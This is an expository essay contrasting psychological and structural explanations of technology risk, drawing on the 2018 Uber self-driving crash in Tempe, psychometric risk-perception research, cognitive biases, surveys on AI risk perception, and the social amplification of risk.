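# Structural and psychological accounts of AI risk

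## What each kind of account tries to explain

Researchers have tried to explain the risks of technology since the late 1960s, and most of their explanations are either psychological or structural. Psychological accounts explain how people respond to a danger in terms of their perceptions, feelings, beliefs and mistakes in reasoning. Structural accounts explain why the danger arises, and why nobody reduces it, in terms of the incentives, competition and institutions that people and organisations face whatever their character. Both kinds now appear in writing about artificial intelligence (AI).

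A psychological account tries to explain why two people react differently to the same news story about AI, with one shrugging and the other losing sleep. It may also help explain why a company puts a system on the road that its own engineers distrust. But everyone involved may have judged the danger correctly and proceeded because a rival was ahead, which calls for a structural account.

Psychological accounts mostly explain how people judge and respond to danger, while structural accounts mostly explain why danger arises and persists. The two overlap. A misjudgement can itself produce a danger, as when a driver trusts a machine too much, and a newspaper's need for readers can shape what those readers fear.

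### The basic terms

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how dangerous something is, which may differ from any measured risk. An incentive is anything that makes one option more attractive than another to the person or firm choosing, such as a bonus, market share, a fine or reputation. An institution is a lasting rule, or a body that makes and enforces rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give legislatures, agencies and courts as examples in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019).

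Structure is the incentives, rivals and institutions around a decision-maker, especially those the decision-maker cannot change alone. Agency is what the decision-maker can do differently. One rough test, which follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is to imagine a more careful person in the same position. If the danger would drop sharply, agency explains much of it, but if the new person would soon give in to the same pressures, the explanation is structural. The answer also depends on whose position is considered. A bonus scheme, for example, is structure for the engineer who works under it but a choice for the executive who wrote it.

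A formal model is a structural account written as mathematics, with actors, choices, payoffs and an outcome that follows from them. For example, suppose two firms test self-driving cars, each with either one or two safety drivers on board. A firm that cuts to one driver gains an advantage worth *b* over a rival that keeps two, and the rival loses *b*. Cutting also brings an expected loss of *c* from crashes. If *b* is larger than *c*, each firm does better by cutting, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps two drivers, cutting yields *b* − *c* and keeping two yields 0. If the rival cuts, cutting yields −*c* and keeping two yields −*b*. So both firms cut, although neither misjudges anything, and their advantages cancel, leaving each with −*c* instead of the 0 they would have had with two drivers each.

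### Three contrasts that do not match the distinction

The distinction between psychological and structural accounts differs from the one between individual and collective accounts, though people often treat them as the same. An account of a fear shared by a whole public, or of an attitude shared by a firm's staff, is both psychological and collective. If an account explains the incentives a single employee faces, it is structural even though it concerns one person.

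Both kinds of account deal with subjective and objective matters. Structural accounts depend partly on beliefs, because an incentive moves people only to the extent that they believe in it. A manager who wrongly thinks that the chief executive is about to close the department will hurry just as much as one who is right. Psychological accounts include risk perception, which is subjective by definition, but also behavior that psychologists can measure to a tenth of a second, such as how long a driver looks away from the road.

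The use of mathematics does not distinguish structural accounts from psychological ones either. The psychometric paradigm, a research programme that explains risk perception by having people rate hazards on many scales, is psychological and relies heavily on statistics, while the essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe is structural and contains no equations. The argument about the two firms would still be structural if it were stated without algebra, as "each cuts because it fears falling behind, and both end up worse off." The algebra adds a precise condition (*b* greater than *c*) under which the conclusion holds, which gives readers something to check when it fails.

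### One crash, several causes

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV travelling at 39 miles per hour struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Experimental software was driving the car, which belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). An employee behind the wheel was supposed to be ready to take over.

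The fullest investigation is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that determines the causes of crashes but does not assign blame. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling for a while on a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. ATG had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect them. The software detected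 an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, delayed braking for one second. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

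This cause is psychological. The investigators call it automation complacency, meaning that people watch an automated system less closely than they should, and miss more of its failures the more rarely it fails. The operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Research on automation finds that humans in general are very poor at this kind of monitoring. The obvious remedies are training, discipline or a more conscientious recruit, but a replacement's attention would probably have drifted too, though perhaps not to the point of watching a television show. ATG later took this into account by installing a camera that triggers a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

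(Herzberg's own decision to cross is on the NTSB's list as well. Methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement. Even here the surroundings mattered: beside the crash site, the strip between the carriageways had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, despite signs forbidding pedestrians to cross, and the city afterwards replaced it with rocks.)

#### The braking that did not happen

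ATG had restricted both systems that could have stopped the car. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. ATG's own software waited one second before braking, and it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact of a crash it could no longer prevent.

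Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off the factory brake: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not rank commands from two systems. ATG said it used the one-second delay because false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. These reasons are plausible, but ATG was able to remove the obstacles once it had stopped road tests. When it resumed them nine months later, it had changed its radar frequencies, left Volvo's brake switched on and dropped the delay. It reported no rise in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

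This cause is partly psychological, because the design assumed that a bored human would stay alert. It is also structural, because it includes the decision to test such immature software at 45 miles per hour on public roads before solving those problems. The NTSB's findings support layers of protection that do not all depend on one person's attention, a remedy that suits both parts.

#### The firm

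The NTSB found that an "inadequate safety culture" lay behind the problems with the operator and the brakes. ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that role. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. ATG could dismiss an employee for using a phone at the wheel, but this was a weak incentive because the chance of detection was small. Over about ten months it caught 18 people, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

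Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, described a leaked email warning senior executives of frequent accidents involving the cars.

About five months before the crash, ATG had also removed the second employee from each car. It said that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more vehicles. The same two drivers could now log twice the miles, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

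Safety culture is the hardest of the causes to classify. The NTSB defines it partly in psychological terms, as the shared values, perceptions and attitudes behind an organisation's approach to safety, but most of its evidence concerns missing departments, procedures and checks. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, put more emphasis on psychology. He applied the term "automation complacency" to the company itself, which had dropped the second employee because everything was going so well. Safety culture can fairly be classed as both structural and psychological, because the operator worked within an organisational structure that was largely the choice of ATG's managers. The NTSB recommended a full safety management system, with written policy, risk assessment, continuing checks and training. By then, ATG had set up an independent safety department and put the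 second person back.

#### The competition

The NTSB did not name competitive pressure as a cause. The evidence for it comes from journalists, and much of it from unnamed employees. In late 2018 Business Insider interviewed seven current and former members of the unit and read internal documents. The employees said its leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel a project that lagged behind its rivals, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. Khosrowshahi had indeed considered closing the unit until a visit in the spring of 2018 changed his mind, according to ABC15, which cited the New York Times. Autofile, citing the same newspaper, reported that ATG was also working towards a driverless service by the end of that year, in a market on which rivals had spent billions. Several of Business Insider's sources said that some staff received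 bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing nine months before the NTSB finished its investigation, concluded that engineers had switched off emergency braking for fear that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The documents support a weaker conclusion. Business Insider found that in November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a target of no more than one "bad experience" per demonstration ride. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the software's hard braking and swerving. The timing suggests a link, but the engineers wrote in their email that they were doing it for safety, because sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users if nobody was ready to take over. The same setting would provide a smoother ride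 and reduce false alarms, so the engineers may have been sincere about safety while also under pressure.

Competition also left firms some choice about safety. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two safety drivers while Uber used one. In the model above, Cruise may have expected to gain less from cutting safety measures or to lose more from a crash. Or the model may leave out something that mattered, such as what Cruise's managers thought acceptable. To whatever extent competition reduced safety, it was a structural cause, and lecturing the engineers would not have removed it. A rule that binds every competitor would remove it, because no firm would then lose ground by being careful. Within one firm, changing what earns a bonus would help.

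#### The state

Weak oversight is the most purely structural cause of the five. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars with a person inside, and it set no safety conditions beyond those for ordinary traffic. California required a permit. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and nobody evaluated them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator to make the assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to have experts review each company's plan before testing began, including its plan for inattentive operators. Reviewing plans for inattentive operators is an institutional remedy for a psychological weakness. The NTSB conceded that no comprehensive study had measured whether stricter state rules made testing safer.

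The causes of the Tempe crash are compatible, but they can support different policies. In testimony to the US Senate that covered this crash, the NTSB linked the large majority of road deaths to human error, which is a reason to automate more driving. Its findings about ATG are a reason to keep a second human in the car while the automated systems are still being developed. The same tension exists in explanations of AI risk in general, and it raises two questions. The first is whether structural accounts replaced psychological ones or only joined them as experts began to write more about incentives and races. The second is whether the two kinds of account conflict when they address the same danger.

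## How people judge the risk of a technology

The psychological study of technological risk grew out of a policy question: how safe is safe enough? In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to answer it in the journal *Science* by inferring what risks people accept from statistics on deaths and money, rather than by asking them. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences. Starr justified it by assuming that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between risks and benefits through trial and error.

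*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, summarises Starr's two main results. The risk that people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, people also accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards others impose on them, such as food preservatives.

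Starr also applied the method to nuclear power. He counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station, treated that number as the risk society had agreed to accept in exchange for electricity, and used it as a standard for reactors. But deaths are evidence of agreement only if people knew about them and could have refused the risk. Someone who breathed smoke from a coal-fired station in the 1960s may not have known about the danger or had a choice.

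In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), a commentary on Starr's results, Otway and Cohen listed two ways to find out which risks people will accept: recorded statistics and psychometric surveys, which ask people directly. Three years later, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published such a survey.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included bicycles, smoking and nuclear power. The participants generally judged current risks to be too high, which counts against Starr's method of treating current risks as the ones society has settled on. The participants also saw little systematic connection between how risky an activity was and how useful it was. However, the levels of risk they would accept did rise with benefit, as Starr had claimed.

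Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then worked with a larger group of 95 lay people (League members and their spouses, college students, and members of a business club) and 15 professionals in risk assessment. They describe the procedure in their 1979 article *Rating the Risks*. Each participant ranked the 30 hazards by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest against it. A score of 12 meant that a hazard was 20 percent riskier than the least risky one, and a score of 200 meant that it was 20 times as risky.

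Participants also rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales: whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether its effects are immediate, whether the people exposed understand it, whether they can control it, whether science understands it, whether it is familiar, whether it kills many at once, whether people dread it, and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal.

The researchers averaged each rating over all the participants, which left 30 numbers for every scale, one per hazard. They then calculated how closely the scales moved together. A correlation of 1 means that two scales rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.71 with the likelihood of death in a mishap and 0.68 with dread. Its correlation with voluntariness, the characteristic at the centre of Starr's account, was −0.05. (Starr had written about which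 risks people accept, rather than how large they think the risks are, so this does not refute him.)

Many of the nine scales overlapped. Hazards that people face voluntarily, for example, also tended to be ones they consider controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a way of replacing overlapping scales with a few broader ones. The analyst looks for a weighted sum of the scales,

*F* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₉*z*₉,

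where each *z* is a hazard's standardised score on one scale, and chooses the weights *w* so that *F* captures as much as possible of the variation among the hazards. The analyst repeats this with the variation that remains, then rotates the results so that each scale counts mainly towards one factor. Two factors were enough for these ratings. One was dread, which combined the feeling of dread with catastrophe and death. The other was unfamiliarity, meaning that a hazard is new, or that its victims or scientists understand it poorly. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles scored low on both.

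The same two factors appeared when the researchers used 18 scales and a much longer list of hazards, sometimes with a third factor for the number of people exposed. A hazard's dread score best predicted how risky lay people thought it was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic brought these findings to a wider scientific readership in *Perception of risk* (1987) and argued that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how the public responds to risk.

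#### Lay people and experts

The professionals ranked the hazards very differently from everyone else. These are some of the ranks, with 1 for the riskiest of the 30:

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
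| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' scores followed the annual number of deaths so closely that Slovic and his co-authors concluded the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' scores. The lay scores followed deaths only moderately. Lay people who were asked to estimate deaths gave answers somewhat like the technical estimates, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the difference. They apparently meant more by "risk" than the number of deaths.

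For nuclear power, part of the gap was about facts. The researchers asked how many more people would die in a disastrous year than in an average one. Almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter gave answers implying at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the next year were about two million to one.

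Lay people can also be reasonable to react strongly to an accident that kills few people. If the accident reveals that engineers do not understand a technology, it justifies a larger increase in the estimated danger than the death toll alone would. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but stricter regulation and lost output cost the nuclear industry far more than the accident's direct damage. Slovic and his co-authors suspected that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. They asked 78 students how strongly an accident with one or two deaths would warn them about each of 30 hazards. A hazard's signal value, as rated by the students, correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the two combined.

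The psychometric results explain differences between hazards better than differences between people, which is their main weakness. When Slovic and colleagues compared individuals' ratings of the same hazard, the average correlation between dread and perceived risk dropped from 0.68 to 0.19. For nuclear power it was 0.24. People dread nuclear power more than bicycles and rate it riskier, but knowing that one person dreads it more than another does is a poor guide to which of them rates it riskier. Some of the drop is statistical, because averaging cancels out careless answers and a scale on which everyone agrees cannot explain why people differ. Gardner and colleagues got stronger results for individuals in 1982 by recruiting 367 people with sharply different views, including environmental campaigners and nuclear engineers.

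The scales may also prompt concerns that people would not have raised themselves. When Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial facilities, nobody mentioned future generations, a concern that had featured in the rating studies. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader objection in 1982, arguing that the method ignores the social processes that determine which risks a society fears.

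### Shortcuts and errors

People rarely have statistics to hand when they judge a risk, so they use mental shortcuts called heuristics. These often work but can lead to systematic errors, called biases.

Availability is the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The researchers told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate deaths from the other 40 causes. Participants generally knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.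 They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many.

Newspapers had a similar slant. Combs and Slovic examined two American papers for alternate months of a year and found about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with participants' estimates, and more strongly once the researchers controlled for the true death rates. Newspaper coverage may make some deaths easier to recall, but editors may also print what readers already care about, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

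Scope neglect means that people's concern barely grows with the size of a problem. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A common explanation is that people picture one oil-soaked bird and pay according to how bad they feel about it.

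Optimism bias is the tendency to think that misfortune is less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. In a study published in 1981, Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish participants to compare their driving with that of others in their group. He found that 88 percent of the Americans and 77 percent of the Swedes considered themselves safer than the median driver. Slovic and colleagues point out that experience helps sustain this belief, because even a bad driver completes trip after trip without a crash. The Uber operator at Tempe had a similar run of uneventful trips to learn from.

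The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a risk by how one feels about it. *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2009), a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which participants, acting as supervisors at a mental hospital, decided whether to discharge a patient. Some read that similar patients had a 20 percent probability of committing a violent act in the months after discharge, while others read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit one. The risk was the same, but 41 percent of those who read about the 20 patients refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21 percent of those who read the probability. Asked what such wording brought to mind, people who read "10%" wrote that very few patients are violent, while people who read "1 out of 10" pictured somebody going crazy and killing people.

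The same heuristic may explain why people tend to think that technologies with greater benefits carry less risk. In reality, risk and benefit tend to rise together, since few people tolerate a dangerous technology that is also useless. Slovic's explanation is that people judge both from one overall good or bad feeling about the technology. Two experiments support this. In one, time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. In the other, researchers told participants that nuclear power had large benefits, and the model predicted that they would also think it safer, though nobody had told them anything about its safety.

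Experts make all of these errors too. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed professional mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with several major causes left out, and the mechanics were only slightly better than students at noticing how much was missing. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the actual height, and all seven ranges missed it.

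### How experts and the public judge AI

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) adapted the psychometric method to AI. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them based in Germany, about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of these for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value (how positive or negative the development would be). The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

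On average, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Both groups gave the developments a negative overall value on average, −4 for the experts and −20 for the public. The differences were statistically significant but mostly small.

The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. The researchers used regression to estimate how much people's ratings of AI's risks and benefits contributed to the value they placed on AI. Among the experts, benefit had a weight of 0.62 and risk a weight of −0.20, so benefit counted about three times as much. Among the public, the weights were 0.70 and −0.36, so benefit counted about twice as much. Both groups gave benefit similar weight, and most of the contrast came from the experts' lower weight on risk.

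These weights may not describe a real weighing of pros and cons. Members of the public who saw more risk also saw much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, against −0.30 among experts), as the affect heuristic predicts. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team on the German public alone, found that average risk and benefit together explained 96.4 percent of the variation in value across the 71 scenarios. People may have traded off risk and benefit consistently, or they may have answered all three questions from one feeling about AI. Averaging over people also raises such figures, as it did for dread.

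The scenarios differ more than the averages do:

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public | Value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | −4 / −22 |
| independently drives cars | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
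| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
| divides society | 44 / 42 | 58 / 47 | −78 / −40 |

Both the public and the experts expected self-driving cars, but only the public thought them risky. The public was also much less sure than the experts that AI will not destroy humanity, and leaned towards expecting a loss of human control. However, the experts saw more risk than the public did on privacy and social division. They were also more worried about AI that writes scientific articles, perhaps because they are academics.

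Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but their table shows the opposite, with the experts rating it −81 and the public −43. The risk ratings are also odd, since both groups rated human extinction as less risky than an AI that knows everything about them. Participants probably took likelihood into account when they rated risk, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely may have given it a low rating even while considering it the worst outcome on the list. Each participant saw only 15 scenarios, so each expert average comes from about 25 people.

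The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 asked 933 Australians how safe AI should be. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94 percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which a passenger's risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would not accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

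Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, says that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the aviation standard. He is comparing a figure based on past aviation deaths with forecasts of an AI catastrophe that has not happened. The ratio shows what those forecasts imply if they are right, rather than how much danger Australians face today. The 94 percent who expect airline safety may be saying what they would demand of AI companies, not what they predict, and only 23 percent of the sample trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

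The German academics were calmer than the public, while the forecasters, researchers and chief executives cited by Noetel gave risk estimates far above what the Australian public would accept.

### Yudkowsky on extinction

Long before these surveys, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people judge the largest risks badly. He drafted *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* in 2006 and published it in 2008 as a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter covers dangers to humanity in general (he wrote a separate one on AI for the same book) and describes about ten findings from psychology and how each would affect people's thinking about human extinction.

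Several of these biases would lead people to underestimate the danger. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so the availability heuristic makes people less likely to take the risk seriously. Yudkowsky cites flood research that also features in *Facts vs. Fears*. In 1962, the geographer Robert Kates found that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently lived through as roughly the worst that could happen. Similarly, a society that has coped with many small disasters may wrongly feel safe from larger ones. Yudkowsky also cites an experiment in which people cared hardly more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000. He infers that several billion human deaths will not seem thousands of times worse than a few million. He adds that extinction seems to put people in a different frame of mind, in which someone who would never hurt a child can suggest that perhaps humanity does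 not deserve to survive.

Other biases on his list could make people overestimate a danger. One is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together more probable than one of them alone. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was only one way the first could happen. A detailed story about how AI destroys the world can be persuasive for the same reason, because each added step makes it more vivid but less probable.

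In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also discusses bystander apathy, people's reluctance to act in an emergency when others are present. This is the nearest he comes to a structural account in the chapter, since the situation holds people back more than their character does. Most of the chapter, though, is about individuals' errors in reasoning. He recommends that people learn about biases and look for them first in their own thinking.

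Yudkowsky recognizes that readers could easily misuse the list of biases. Anyone who dislikes a conclusion can find some bias that might have produced it, so he advises critics to show that the other side has its facts wrong before they speculate about its psychology. The advice applies equally to people who dismiss AI risk as science fiction and to people, including Yudkowsky, who think others underestimate it.

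### When disagreement is evidence of bias

People's probability judgements are biased if they tend to be too high or tend to be too low, so showing bias requires knowing the correct probabilities. The study of 41 causes of death could show bias because public health statistics supplied those probabilities.

The risk of nuclear power was already harder to estimate. The figure of 3,300 deaths that made the public's estimates look extreme came from the Reactor Safety Study, which had to rely partly on judgement. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that it had understated its own uncertainty by an unknown amount. This finding vindicated people who suspected that the engineers were too sure of themselves, but not those who expected 100,000 deaths.

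Catastrophic risk from AI has no agreed *p*\*, because nobody can count past cases and the experts disagree. Noetel gives ranges of 2 to 12 percent by 2100 for forecasters and 2 to 25 percent for AI researchers and company heads. If a member of the public says 20 percent and a professor says 1 percent, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

The usual solution is to take the expert's answer as the benchmark, but knowing how AI systems work now may not tell experts what AI could do to the world over decades. It does give them an advantage over someone who has never used a language model and may be picturing a film. However, the engineers with the clay embankment were working on a far more familiar problem, and their predictions were still wrong. Brauner and colleagues themselves cite evidence that experts forecast only slightly better than lay people, and a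 study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. Experts may also have motives of their own, a concern that is strongest for the companies that build AI.

Forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments are better candidates because their forecasts have been checked. But their records come mostly from questions that were resolved within a few years. Nobody has been able to test whether skill at those questions carries over to a catastrophe that would happen only once, perhaps late in this century.

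Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same *p*\*. The German academics weighted benefit three times as heavily as risk and the public weighted it twice as heavily, and statistics cannot show that either ratio is wrong. The Australians who refused a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in return for longer lives may have fully understood the offer. Slovic and colleagues argued in the 1980s that even defining "risk" involves such choices, since someone must decide whether dread or harm to future generations should count. They also argued that scientists have no special authority to make these choices.

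Researchers can still find some biases without knowing the true risk, by looking for answers that contradict each other. The same risk led to different decisions about the hospital's patients, and researchers can see that without knowing how dangerous the patients really were. For AI, a pollster could tell one group that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and tell another that the delay would cut it from 5 percent to 4 percent. If both groups supported the delay equally, that would suggest that the size of the reduction had little effect on their support. It would not show whether 5 percent was a sensible estimate.

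## How messages about risk change what people think and do

Risk communication is the exchange of messages about a risk among experts, officials, firms, the media and the public. According to the simplest theory of it, the information-deficit view, people object to a technology because they lack facts, and their objections will fade as experts supply those facts. This view appealed to experts who thought nuclear power was much safer than the public did, and lay people do get some facts about risk wrong.

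The history of nuclear power counts against the deficit view. Freudenburg and Pastor (1992) point out in *Public Responses to Technological Risks* that Americans turned against nuclear power after a decades-long publicity campaign that cost many millions of dollars. Nearly five million people saw the US Atomic Energy Commission's exhibits and demonstrations in 1967 alone. Support later fell even in towns that had welcomed reactors, and some of the steepest falls followed news of the accident at Three Mile Island. People were responding to information other than what the industry had chosen for them.

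Freudenburg and Pastor cite studies from the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Korea that link campaigns promoting acceptance of nuclear waste sites and similar facilities to growing opposition. These are correlations, and governments probably campaign hardest where they expect resistance, so opposition might have grown anyway. The studies undermine the claim that facts reliably win people over, but they do not prove that campaigns backfire.

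Some of the official facts were also doubtful. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that the average American was more likely to be killed by a falling meteorite than by a nuclear power station. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. When a later analyst compared the study's estimates with operating experience, every observed value fell outside the study's 90 percent confidence bands, which should have contained about nine in ten of them.

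The deficit view also assumes that the dispute is about facts. A farm family near a planned toxic waste incinerator may accept the engineers' estimate of the risk and still object that other people made the decision and will get the benefits.

### From an event to its consequences

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public reactions. The social amplification of risk is the process by which media, groups and institutions strengthen or weaken the public response to a hazard. The term comes from communications theory, in which "amplification" includes weakening a signal.

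The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak or a scientific report. People learn of it through signals, a few from direct experience and most from other people. The signals pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations: scientists, the institution that manages the risk, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and friends and colleagues. Each station selects some signals, interprets them and passes on a new version. For example, when a report says that a factory emits a certain amount of a pollutant, stations may add a conclusion (the pollutant threatens health), a judgement (the amount exceeds the legal limit) and a symbol (this is what big business does).

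The selection of which risks to report can begin with experts. In 1984, during public alarm about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and water. As a result, journalists and politicians heard about the cancer risks of exposure through food and water, but not through the air.

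Kasperson and colleagues name four features of news coverage that can strengthen people's response to a risk: its volume, disagreement among experts, drama, and the associations of particular words. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Balanced coverage may not calm people once they are frightened because, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, it is harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

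People then decide what the information means. They use the heuristics that psychologists study, but also draw on their values and the groups they belong to. They ask whether the event is a sign of worse to come, and may start to avoid a place or product that has become associated with danger.

People's responses to messages about risk have secondary effects, which can include lost sales, lower house prices, new regulation, lawsuits and distrust of related technologies. Switzerland once recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25 percent. Secondary effects can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown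 and restart are the riskiest stages of operation.

The process can also work in the other direction. Kasperson and colleagues thought that the public paid too little attention to smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt, and that weak responses like these can delay protection people need.

### Objections to the framework

Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and hoped that it would lead to a theory. Its main weakness is that it organises explanations but provides no way to calculate how much each contributed or to rule one out. If a town rejects a waste site, a psychologist might cite dread, a political scientist a mayor who needed votes, and a sociologist the agency's history of concealing leaks. The framework has room for all three explanations. It would also have room for the opposite outcome, describing the town's acceptance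 of the site as weakened risk, so it doesn't predict whether the town will accept or reject the site.

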